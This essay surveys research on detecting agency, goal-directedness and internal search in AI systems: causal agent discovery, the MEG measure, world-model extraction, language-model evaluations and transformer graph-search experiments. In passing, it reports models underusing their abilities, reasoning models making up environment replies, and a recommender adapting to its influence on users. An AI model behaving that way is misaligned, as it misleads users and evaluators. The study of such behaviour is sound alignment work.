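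A single program can contain two agents. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a common design has a critic that estimates the reward for each action and an actor that uses those estimates to choose an action. The algorithms find that the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and that the critic's utility depends on how close that estimate is to the real reward. If the modeller includes fewer variables, the algorithms find only one agent in the same program.

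The mechanised graph can also reveal influence that the game graph does not show. Researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for *predicted* clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually train the click predictor on past users' clicks. If people reacted differently to recommended content, the predictor would change, and so would the recommendations. The recommender therefore adapts to how it influences people, although the game graph shows no incentive to influence them.

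### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem states that the first two algorithms together return the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Agents respond optimally to every change in a mechanism.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
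5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The other two theorems concern translation between game graphs and mechanised graphs. Under these assumptions, converting a game graph to a mechanised graph and back always returns the original. Starting from a mechanised graph, the round trip returns the original only if every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge. The recommender's click predictor has an incoming arrow but no incoming terminal edge, so its arrow disappears from the game graph.

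Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. If a human and a robot assistant share a utility, the second algorithm merges them into one agent. The algorithm also misses an agent whose choice affects its own payoff only through another agent's reaction. I expect the second assumption to cause at least as much trouble for trained networks, but the paper's weaker conditions help with this.

 

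Under those conditions, the algorithms will find a decision as long as the model includes the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, the utility matters enough to affect behaviour, and the available interventions change the best policy in a way the agent can respond to. However, they may also produce false positives. The full guarantee excludes these partly through the fourth assumption, which is that only decisions adapt in the way the algorithms detect. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithms can reconstruct a game between ideal players, but not that an unfamiliar system is such a game.

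### The modeller chooses the variables

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision. Leaving out correctness instead keeps the blueprint as the decision but makes the thermometer its utility. All three descriptions are reasonable, since a designer did make these choices, but the second doesn't show that a thermometer deliberates.

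Ryan Carey raised a deeper objection in a comment on *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), a forum post that summarises the paper. The definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come divided this way. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

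Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the formalism relies on the division but replied that a repeated game provides a natural one. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a payout. Its policy in round two depends on its choice and payout in round one, and the payout depends on the machines' odds. Leaving out the first round's choice and payout turns this chain into a direct arrow from the odds to the policy. Merging the two rounds' odds into one variable and their policies into another then gives a mechanised causal graph in which the program is an agent. Everitt also said that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, and so reflects a decision by evolution.

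This answers part of the objection. Someone who knows the object-level variables and what counts as a round can derive the mechanisms, but someone still has to choose both. In the master's thesis *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (2024), which Everitt co-supervised, Ånestrand models the learning process explicitly and still finds it unclear in some cases what should count as a mechanism. Ånestrand suggests treating a system as part of the environment if its behaviour keeps changing from one step to the next, and also notes that a mechanism can settle on a value without optimising for anything.

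Later work disagrees about whether this dependence is a defect. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) accept it and argue further that a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and its adaptivity all depend on the observer's frame of reference. For example, a fixed policy counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the system must be able to respond to the same input in a new way. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. That is a drawback, but rejecting frame-dependence does not provide a way to choose the variables.

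### Testing a trained network

For a network trained on the mouse's problem, the variables outside the network are easy to name: its move, its resulting position and whether it gets the cheese. The experimenter can change the ice and the cheese in a simulator and learn the network's policy by running many trials, without decoding any activations. The experimenter doesn't need to know which variable is the network's goal, but must include that variable. If the real utility is missing, the algorithms label its causes as utilities instead.

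The algorithm slows down quickly as variables are added. zac_kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But before the algorithm can rule out an arrow between two variables, it has to try every setting of the others. With 20 two-valued variables, each pair requires 2¹⁸ = 262,144 settings. Kenton suggested merging variables to save time, and expected this to preserve whether there is an agent, though not how many there are. Everitt considered conceptual clarification the main value of the work and called the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant".

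A bigger decision is whether the test lets the network adapt through retraining. Most networks trained by reinforcement learning have fixed weights afterwards, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a policy is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The policy together with its training process is an agent, since retraining would produce a different policy. They treat a thermostat the same way. It would not adjust if the heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. They see it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But the training program is already known to optimise, so a test that includes retraining cannot show whether the network itself searches.

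Alternatively, we can keep the weights fixed and let the network get evidence of the change during a run. For example, a language model might choose differently if its prompt includes the fact that the ice now reverses every step. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by proposing interventions at different timescales, from evolution to a single lifetime, and treating adaptation as a matter of degree. A network could then pass the test across training runs even if it fails within a single run.

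Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, amend the definition similarly. Their "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions relate to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. A system can meet each requirement to a different degree. They argue that language models adapt to context but represent outcomes only through correlations between prompts and responses, while a thermostat does not represent outcomes or adapt. They do not test these judgements by experiment. Kenton and colleagues' experiments do not measure whether a system represents outcomes, and checking this might require looking inside the system.

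Applying the original test to a network's internal parts does little to locate a search. Suppose the object-level variables are activations and the mechanisms are the weights that compute them. While the weights stay fixed, no mechanism responds to anything, so the network contains no decisions under this test. When the objective changes during training, gradient descent adjusts the weights of most units that affect the output, so nearly every unit would look like a decision.

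### Lookup tables that pass

A lookup table can pass the test if the test allows retraining after each change. Take a table with a single entry for the mouse's move. Whenever the ice or the cheese changes, a training program tries both moves many times and stores the one that won more cheese. The entry then changes just as the ideal mouse's policy does, and with consistent tie-breaking the algorithms mark *D* as a decision and *U* as its utility. The finished table only retrieves the stored move, because the training program has already compared the two.

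A lookup table can also pass a test that requires adaptation within a run. In a deterministic version of the mouse's world, the mouse's position can match its choice, be the opposite of its choice, always be right or always be left. The mouse can get the cheese only on the right, only on the left, always or never. These two sets of four options make 16 possible worlds. A table with 16 rows can store the best move for each, with "right" as the default in the 12 worlds where the choice makes no difference. Given the current world as input, this table responds to every intervention as an ideal agent would, without retraining and without comparing anything.

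Such tables grow quickly. With ten moves and ten positions, there are 10¹⁰ ways for position to depend on choice and 1,024 ways to place cheese on the squares, so a complete table needs about ten trillion rows. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a lookup table would be infeasible in any complex setting, and that a widely competent system must therefore have an internal world model and use it continuously. The first claim is persuasive, but the second does not account for compact rules. For the original mouse, "go right if *p* and *q* are both above or both below one half, otherwise go left" covers infinitely many worlds without comparing the two moves. Wide adaptation makes search more plausible, especially where nobody can find such a shortcut, but does not prove it.

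*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents, including ones tested only on goals that combine two different subgoals. The proofs recover the model from the actions the agent takes for different goals. They treat the agent as a mapping from situations and goals to actions, so they would apply equally to an enormous lookup table that met the performance requirement. They show that the agent contains the predictive information, but not that any part of the agent uses it to compare options.

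A network can also search and still fail Kenton and colleagues' test. Breadth-first search in the ring maze uses a fixed assumption about what "right" does. If an experimenter swaps the effects of "left" and "right" without changing the program, it will explore the same cells, find the same route and output "right, right" every time, however often it ends up in the wrong place.

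## What can be concluded from behaviour alone?

Kenton and colleagues' test changes what a system's actions lead to and checks whether its policy adapts. Psychologists use a similar test, called *outcome devaluation*, to find out whether an animal acts on what it expects to happen or out of habit. The animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then puts the animal off one flavour, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and brings the animal back to the levers. An animal that works out what each lever leads to will avoid the lever for that flavour at once. A habit reflects how rewarding each lever was in the past, and both were equally rewarding, so an animal acting out of habit will still press either one. The levers deliver no pellets during this test, because the animal could learn a new habit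 from tasting the flavour it now dislikes. The second lever shows whether the animal has merely lost interest in pressing.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) explains that animals can pass this test early in training and fail it after long practice. The lever press looks the same throughout, and the difference appears only when the outcome changes. An experimenter can also change the route to an outcome, as with the new wall in the ring maze.

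### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) builds this kind of comparison into a game of many rounds, called the *two-step task*. The player chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state *a* in 70% of rounds and to state *b* in the other 30%, while B does the reverse. In either state the player chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

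Suppose the player chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition and wins. A habit learner credits A and chooses it again. A planner credits *b* and switches to B, which usually leads there. Researchers call the planner *model-based*, because it uses a model of which choice leads where, and the habit learner *model-free*.

In a simplified version with only one option in each state, every value starts at 0.5. A win moves a value halfway towards 1, and a loss moves it halfway towards 0. After the win in *b*, the planner values *b* at 0.75 and *a* at 0.5. It therefore values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The habit learner raises A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5.

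| Result after choosing A | Planner's values (A, B) | Planner's next choice | Habit learner's values (A, B) | Habit learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 0.675, 0.575 | A | 0.75, 0.5 | A |
| Common transition, loss | 0.325, 0.425 | B | 0.25, 0.5 | B |
| Rare transition, win | 0.575, 0.675 | B | 0.75, 0.5 | A |
| Rare transition, loss | 0.425, 0.325 | A | 0.25, 0.5 | B |

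The two differ only after rare transitions. Daw and colleagues found both influences in human players' choices. On a broad definition of search, even the habit learner searches a little, because it compares two stored values. The task tests more narrowly whether the player calculates those values from predicted consequences.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network over many games of a version of this task. The weights stayed fixed during each new game, so the network adapted through its activations, which carry information from one round to the next. Its choices followed the planner's pattern. Wang and colleagues concluded that the training algorithm had produced a second, more efficient learning algorithm in the network's activity. If so, we cannot infer how a trained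 network chooses from the fact that its training algorithm was model-free.

### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues had already described two ways to produce the planner's pattern without planning. One is a "reward-as-cue" agent, which uses the last result as a signal for what to do next and learns four rules by model-free learning. It chooses A after a win in *a* or a loss in *b*, and B after a win in *b* or a loss in *a*. The agent therefore makes the planner's choice in every row of the table without computing where A or B leads.

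This agent is fairly easy to identify, because its choice depends only on the last round. A planner's values also reflect earlier rounds, whose influence fades gradually. The second agent, "latent-state", shows the same fading. It estimates which state currently gives more reward, updates that estimate after each round, and follows a fixed rule that picks A if *a* is better and B if *b* is. In simulations it won about as often as the planner. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by fitting models of both to the simulated choices, because the model that generated the choices always fit best. But this method works only if the researcher has thought of the right alternative.

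Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, made this comparison for recurrent networks they had trained on the task themselves. The planner and latent-state models both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state model matched the networks' choice probabilities from round to round. More training brought the networks closer to the latent-state model. A clever habit is therefore the more likely explanation for such networks, though this does not prove that Wang and colleagues' network used one.

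A network also has little reason to plan in the original task. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found in simulations that planning does not improve performance on it. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the planner won 55.7% of rounds and the habit learner 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. They then raised the probability of the common transition to 80% and made the chance of winning in each state alternate between 80% and 20%. With these changes, the planner won 64.9% of rounds and the habit learner 59.4%.

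This change made even the plain habit learner seem to respond to rare transitions. When the learner strongly favoured an option, that option was usually the better one, so a common transition followed by a win was more likely. The learner then repeated the choice largely because it already favoured that option. The effect disappeared when the analysis accounted for whether each choice had been correct.

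A better remedy for fixed habits is to reverse the transitions from time to time, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. If A now usually leads to *b*, a planner that has noticed the reversal responds to a win in *b* by choosing A, while both of Akam and colleagues' agents would still choose B. An agent with a separate set of rules for each arrangement could pass this version too. Each new test rules out the habits known so far, so any habit that still passes must be more complicated. People may also develop such habits, since after long practice at the original task they keep making planner-like choices even under a mental load that normally disrupts planning.

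### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers ask how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, instead of trying to infer its algorithm. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

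To compute it, an experimenter first picks a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success on that function, there is a policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. Such a policy predicts what the system would do if it had this goal and this much competence, and it assumes nothing else. MEG takes whichever of these policies predicts the real behaviour best and measures its advantage over random guessing:

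MEG = max over π′ of the average of Σ [ ln π′(*d* | *o*) − ln(1/*k*) ]

Here *d* is the action the system takes, *o* is what it observes, *k* is the number of available actions, and π′ ranges over the as-random-as-possible policies. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and the average is taken over its actual behaviour. For a single decision, π′ gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility of that action). A β of zero gives random choice, and a larger β favours the better action more strongly.

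A mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the correct action a weight of 2 and the wrong one 0.5, so the predicted probability of the correct action is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

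Doubling all the utilities leaves the MEG score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that reaches it 80% of the time, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

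If the utility function is unknown, the experimenter can choose the variables it might depend on and take the highest MEG over all functions of those variables. In the mouse example, this means comparing only three cases, in which the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or is indifferent. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues train a neural network to find the utility function that fits best. Training may miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound on the highest MEG.

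MEG can give different results depending on whether the utility function is known. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to several and measured MEG for the best policy at each size. With the true utility function, MEG fell as the goal area grew, because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. With an unknown utility function, MEG stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those were the only goals.

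A system's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score depends heavily on which variables are chosen. If a policy's own actions count as the outcome, any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. Leaving out the variable that a system pursues can make the score misleadingly low. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour is not enough.

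MEG needs no access to activations, so it cannot detect search. A table that stores "go left" and "go right" for the two cheese positions scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that imagines both moves and compares them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also applying MEG to utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states, but that test would no longer be purely behavioural.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

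Behaviour can reveal more about what a system knows. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. It also assumes that the chances of moving from one state to another stay constant and that the agent sees the full state. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its goals can be sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ caps its failure rate relative to an ideal agent.

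Let *P* be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The theorem guarantees that someone who can query the agent can estimate *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 with 11 subgoals and 0.065 with 101. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of subgoals at the same failure rate.

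The experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the mouse on ice, whose steps to the right succeed with probability 0.75, can return to the middle and try again. The experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet either by going left first and then having *at most* *k* successes in 20 steps to the right, or by going right first and then having *more than* *k*. Its first move shows which outcome it considers more likely. The chance of more than 14 successes is 62%, and the chance of more than 15 is 41%. An ideal agent therefore changes its bet between *k* = 14 and *k* = 15, and the experimenter estimates the probability as 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The experimenter can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state and action. This requires stating goals in terms of states and actions, but not looking inside the agent.

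Goals need at least two subgoals, because *General agents contain world models* also proves that an agent can be optimal at goals about the next state while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. But the procedure can work even when the theorem's conditions fail. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, trained agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the extracted model's accuracy. The model's average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

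*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* drops two of the assumptions. First, the agent may act at random, provided that δ is below one half. Otherwise it could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. Second, the agent doesn't have to see the full state. The result holds even if all states look the same to it. This is possible because the goals concern the real states and have no time limit, so after the first move an agent can wander at random and still succeed as often as any agent could. The paper notes that the result might be false if there were a penalty for taking longer.

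This also shows why having a world model does not imply planning. In the partially observable case, the agent only has to judge which bet is likelier when it makes its first move, which doesn't require forming a sequence of steps or comparing routes. It need not even calculate the odds, because training could have stored a rule such as "go left first if *k* is 15 or more". An observer who finds the threshold can recover the probability of 0.75 even if the agent only applies this stored rule. Conversely, an agent with a good model might plan so badly that the procedure fails to recover the model.

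### Tests on language models

A low score on a task can mean that a system is not trying or that it is not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring performance relative to ability:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. To find out how well the model could measure, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well throughout. If random towers averaged 15 cm, towers built with full use of its ability averaged 17 cm, and the model's actual towers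 averaged 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness would be (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Most models scored below 1. They took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro even produced a note that it should probably measure again, then went ahead with one measurement per block. Encouragement in the prompt helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. But the scores are a poor guide to current systems, because Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024. They also left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies.

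The metric also assumes that a model understands how the subtasks fit together, and it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief might take fewer measurements because it is pursuing brevity. A score of 1 also doesn't imply search, since a stored rule to measure every block ten times could be enough to achieve it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, navigated grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares with varying numbers of walls. It received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one step at a time. Its steps were less accurate in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly affect accuracy.

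The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. If so, this heuristic competed with the stated goal, and the average success rate of 98.9% would not have revealed it.

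They then trained probes on activations from just before the model started reasoning, to predict what each square contained. A small network got up to about 76% of squares right, while a linear probe got only 39% in the same setting. The decoded maps were blurry, but usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions. This allowed a new test of whether a wrong step would have been right on the map decoded from the model. On average, 58% of wrong steps were. Some of those matches may be luck, because a blurry map can make a wrong step look right. In most conditions, the true grid also explained the model's steps better than the single most likely decoded map.

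A second probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. It got the first step right in 41.5% of cases before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five steps right in 7.3% of cases. Uniform guessing would do so in 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline for steps towards a known goal.

Changing the activations gave less support. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids with the model or the goal in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Patching single layers at positions similar to those the probes had read had no effect. The study shows that information about the map and future steps is present, but not that the model uses that information to choose its steps. The study also had to specify far more about what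 the activations might represent than the behavioural tests did, because every probe needed labels for squares or steps.

### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its behaviour fits all three. Dennett's approach allows several descriptions to be equally valid if each predicts well. On that view, a goal-directedness score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system.

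Some of their other arguments are weaker. They point out that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. MEG is zero for every policy in that maze, which seems reasonable, and the experimenter can put the cheese back and measure again. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is evidence against those classifiers, but other methods could still succeed, especially ones that use activations.

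The example of two mice is harder to answer. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the simple causal model behind MEG no longer applies, and the more complex models that could replace it quickly become impractical to compute. This limits MEG in settings where AI systems interact with people and with each other.

The main reply is that a relative measure can still be informative. A car's speed depends on the reference point, but everyone who measures it against the road gets the same number. Likewise, anyone who chooses the same variables and utility function will find that the 80% mouse scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues already describe MEG as the evidence a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions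 and keep to suitable settings.

When several goals fit the behaviour, experimenters can sometimes narrow down which one is real by creating a situation where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. For example, they could put cheese on one side of a maze and olives on the other. A mouse that only wants to stop being hungry, rather than cheese in particular, might go either way. But experimenters have to think of such a test first, and goals that would lead to the same action in every situation they can create will always get the same score.

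## Does training produce search when a problem demands it?

If several algorithms can produce the same behaviour, it helps to know which ones training tends to find. Researchers have argued about this in general terms, and they have also trained small networks on problems that seem to need search, then worked out which algorithms the networks had learned.

### Short programs and limited computation

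Hubinger and colleagues expect training to produce search mainly because training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short description of a very complicated policy. In a maze of two rows and three columns, each of the seven borders between neighbouring cells can be open or walled. This gives 2⁷ = 128 mazes and, with 30 choices of start and goal, 3,840 problems, which a table could store. A ten-by-ten maze has 180 borders, so there are about 10⁵⁴ possible mazes, but breadth-first search is still the same few lines of code. The argument is stronger when tasks vary, because a procedure that works out a problem's important features as it runs doesn't need them stored beforehand.

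Wentworth added two arguments. First, some shortcuts help with many different goals. Someone who knows where the bridges are in a city can plan almost any route across the river faster. Second, search problems contain smaller search problems, such as getting to the bridge. A retargetable procedure, meaning one that accepts any goal, can solve these too, which is a reason to expect training to favour it.

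Ivan Vendrov argued the opposite in *inner search processes are not compute efficient*. The shortest program is often very inefficient to run. Bogosort, for example, shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, and a list of ten different items has 3.6 million possible orders. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a calculation of fixed size. Vendrov's example allows at most 50 consecutive steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Within such limits, computation used to evaluate candidates can't be used for better rules.

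The compression argument is also weaker for transformers because, as *Searching for Search* describes, they must learn the same computation separately in each layer that uses it. A search that evaluates candidates in ten layers needs ten copies of the evaluation, which makes its description longer.

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly because they define "search" differently. Vendrov means a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best one. Wentworth means any process that solves problems from a broad class, which could include solving equations directly. Training might well favour search in Wentworth's sense without favouring it in Vendrov's. Vendrov also makes an exception for problems with few regularities, such as random mazes, where no shortcut works as well as search. Most of the experiments below use random graphs, which are close to this best case for search. They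 can show that training can produce search, but not how often it does so on ordinary tasks.

### Growing sets of reachable vertices

A graph is a set of points, called vertices or nodes, with edges between some of them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers a list of one-way edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex. In a single forward pass, the network had to output the next vertex on a path to the goal.

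The network's accuracy depended heavily on its training graphs. In simple random graphs, the network rarely has to look more than one or two steps ahead to find the right next vertex. A network trained on such graphs was right 93% of the time when it had to look four steps ahead, but only 26% of the time at five. Saparov and colleagues then designed graphs on which heuristics would not help and made every distance equally common. A six-layer network trained on these was at least 96% accurate at every distance up to 20 steps.

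To find out how the network did this, they used *attention*, the operation by which a transformer moves information. Each symbol in the input has its own list of activations, and attention lets each position copy information from others, with a weight for each. The analysis handles one input at a time:

1. Set each attention weight in the last layer to zero, or to a large value, and keep those whose change clearly lowers the score of the network's answer.
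2. Do the same in earlier layers, also keeping weights that strongly affect the ones already found.
3. Replace one vertex's name in the input with an unused name, or erase one position, and check which of the selected weights respond. This shows what information each copying step depends on.
4. Work upwards from the input. Accept a copying step only if the information it depends on has already arrived, and drop any step that does not lead to the output.

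The resulting diagram shows what the network copied and where. The method requires knowing which input symbols name vertices, but not knowing the algorithm in advance or what any direction in the activations means. To interpret the diagrams, however, Saparov and colleagues checked them against the specific hypothesis that the network stores, at every vertex, the set of vertices reachable from it (or the set from which it can be reached). Under this hypothesis, each layer expands a vertex's set by adding the set stored at another vertex on its edge.

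Take a path of eight vertices, with one-way edges from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on. If every vertex always merges with the farthest one in its set, the sets grow like this:

| Stage | Set at vertex 1 | Set at vertex 3 | Set at vertex 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the edges | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| First merge | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| Second merge | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–8 |
| Third merge | 1–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 |

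Vertex 1 reaches vertex 8, seven steps away, after three merges, because each merge can double the distance covered. An algorithm that moved one edge per layer would need six more layers after reading the edges. If the start has several neighbours, the right next vertex is one whose set contains the goal. This counts as search in the broad sense because it tests alternatives, but the network does not write out complete routes and score them.

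The hypothesis explained between 92% and 99% of examples for the network trained on the specially designed graphs, and at most 5% for an untrained network. The trained network's merges were often smaller than those in the table because it had more layers than it needed.

These percentages should be read with caution because the method can find the algorithm even when the network answers incorrectly. For the network trained on simple random graphs, it did so in 88% of examples at five steps, where the network was right only 26% of the time. An unbroken chain of merges shows that information about the path reached the output position, but not that the network used it correctly to choose.

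### Bigger graphs and bigger networks

Training became less reliable as the graphs grew. With eight layers and up to 50 vertices, hardly any of the 14 random starting points led to a network that learned the task. Eight layers should be plenty for such graphs if the search distance doubles with each layer, so the difficulty lies in finding the algorithm. Saparov and colleagues then fixed the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and varied the network from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Larger networks did not consistently learn the task with less training.

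Letting the network write out its steps did not solve the problem either. Three layers were enough to continue a written-out depth-first search, but learning still got harder on larger graphs, whatever the network's size. These networks are far smaller than current language models, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger networks, or a better order of training examples, might succeed.

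Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain one way training goes wrong. Their networks had to identify which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. In the simplified transformer they analyse, each layer multiplies three copies of its current information about which nodes can reach which others, so it can triple the number of steps covered. Two layers can cover 3² = 9 steps, and *L* layers can cover 3^*L*.

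Standard two-layer transformers trained to tell which nodes are connected in random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, they got almost none completely right, although no two connected nodes were more than nine steps apart. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training graphs with longer paths than the network can handle. The correct algorithm fails on those graphs, so training rewards a heuristic that calls two nodes connected if both have many edges. When they removed the graphs whose paths were too long, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm. So training on harder problems can make a network less likely to learn search, if the problems are too hard for its number of layers.

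Some problems appear to demand search but can be solved without it. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained transformers on pairs of vertices from one fixed graph, so the networks had to store the graph's structure in their weights. In a grid whose edges all point right or up, a path from one point to another exists exactly when neither coordinate decreases. For example, (1, 2) has a path to (3, 2) but not to (3, 1). A network that learns the coordinates only has to compare them. Transformers did well on such grids, and larger transformers did better. They struggled on graphs made of many separate chains, which have no such simple coordinate layout, and making the network larger did not help as much.

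### Working backwards from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a six-layer transformer that finds the path from the root of a 16-node tree to one of its leaves (nodes without children). After training on 150,000 trees, the network got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

The network works backwards from the goal. The first layer attaches each node's parent to that node and copies the goal to the position where the answer will appear. Layer two can then look up the goal's parent, and each later layer can look up the parent of the node the previous layer found. If the goal is four steps below the current node, layer three finds the goal's grandparent, and layer four finds the node directly below the current one, which is the right next step. Six layers can climb up to five edges.

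To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with the output it produced for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the layer passes on only that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

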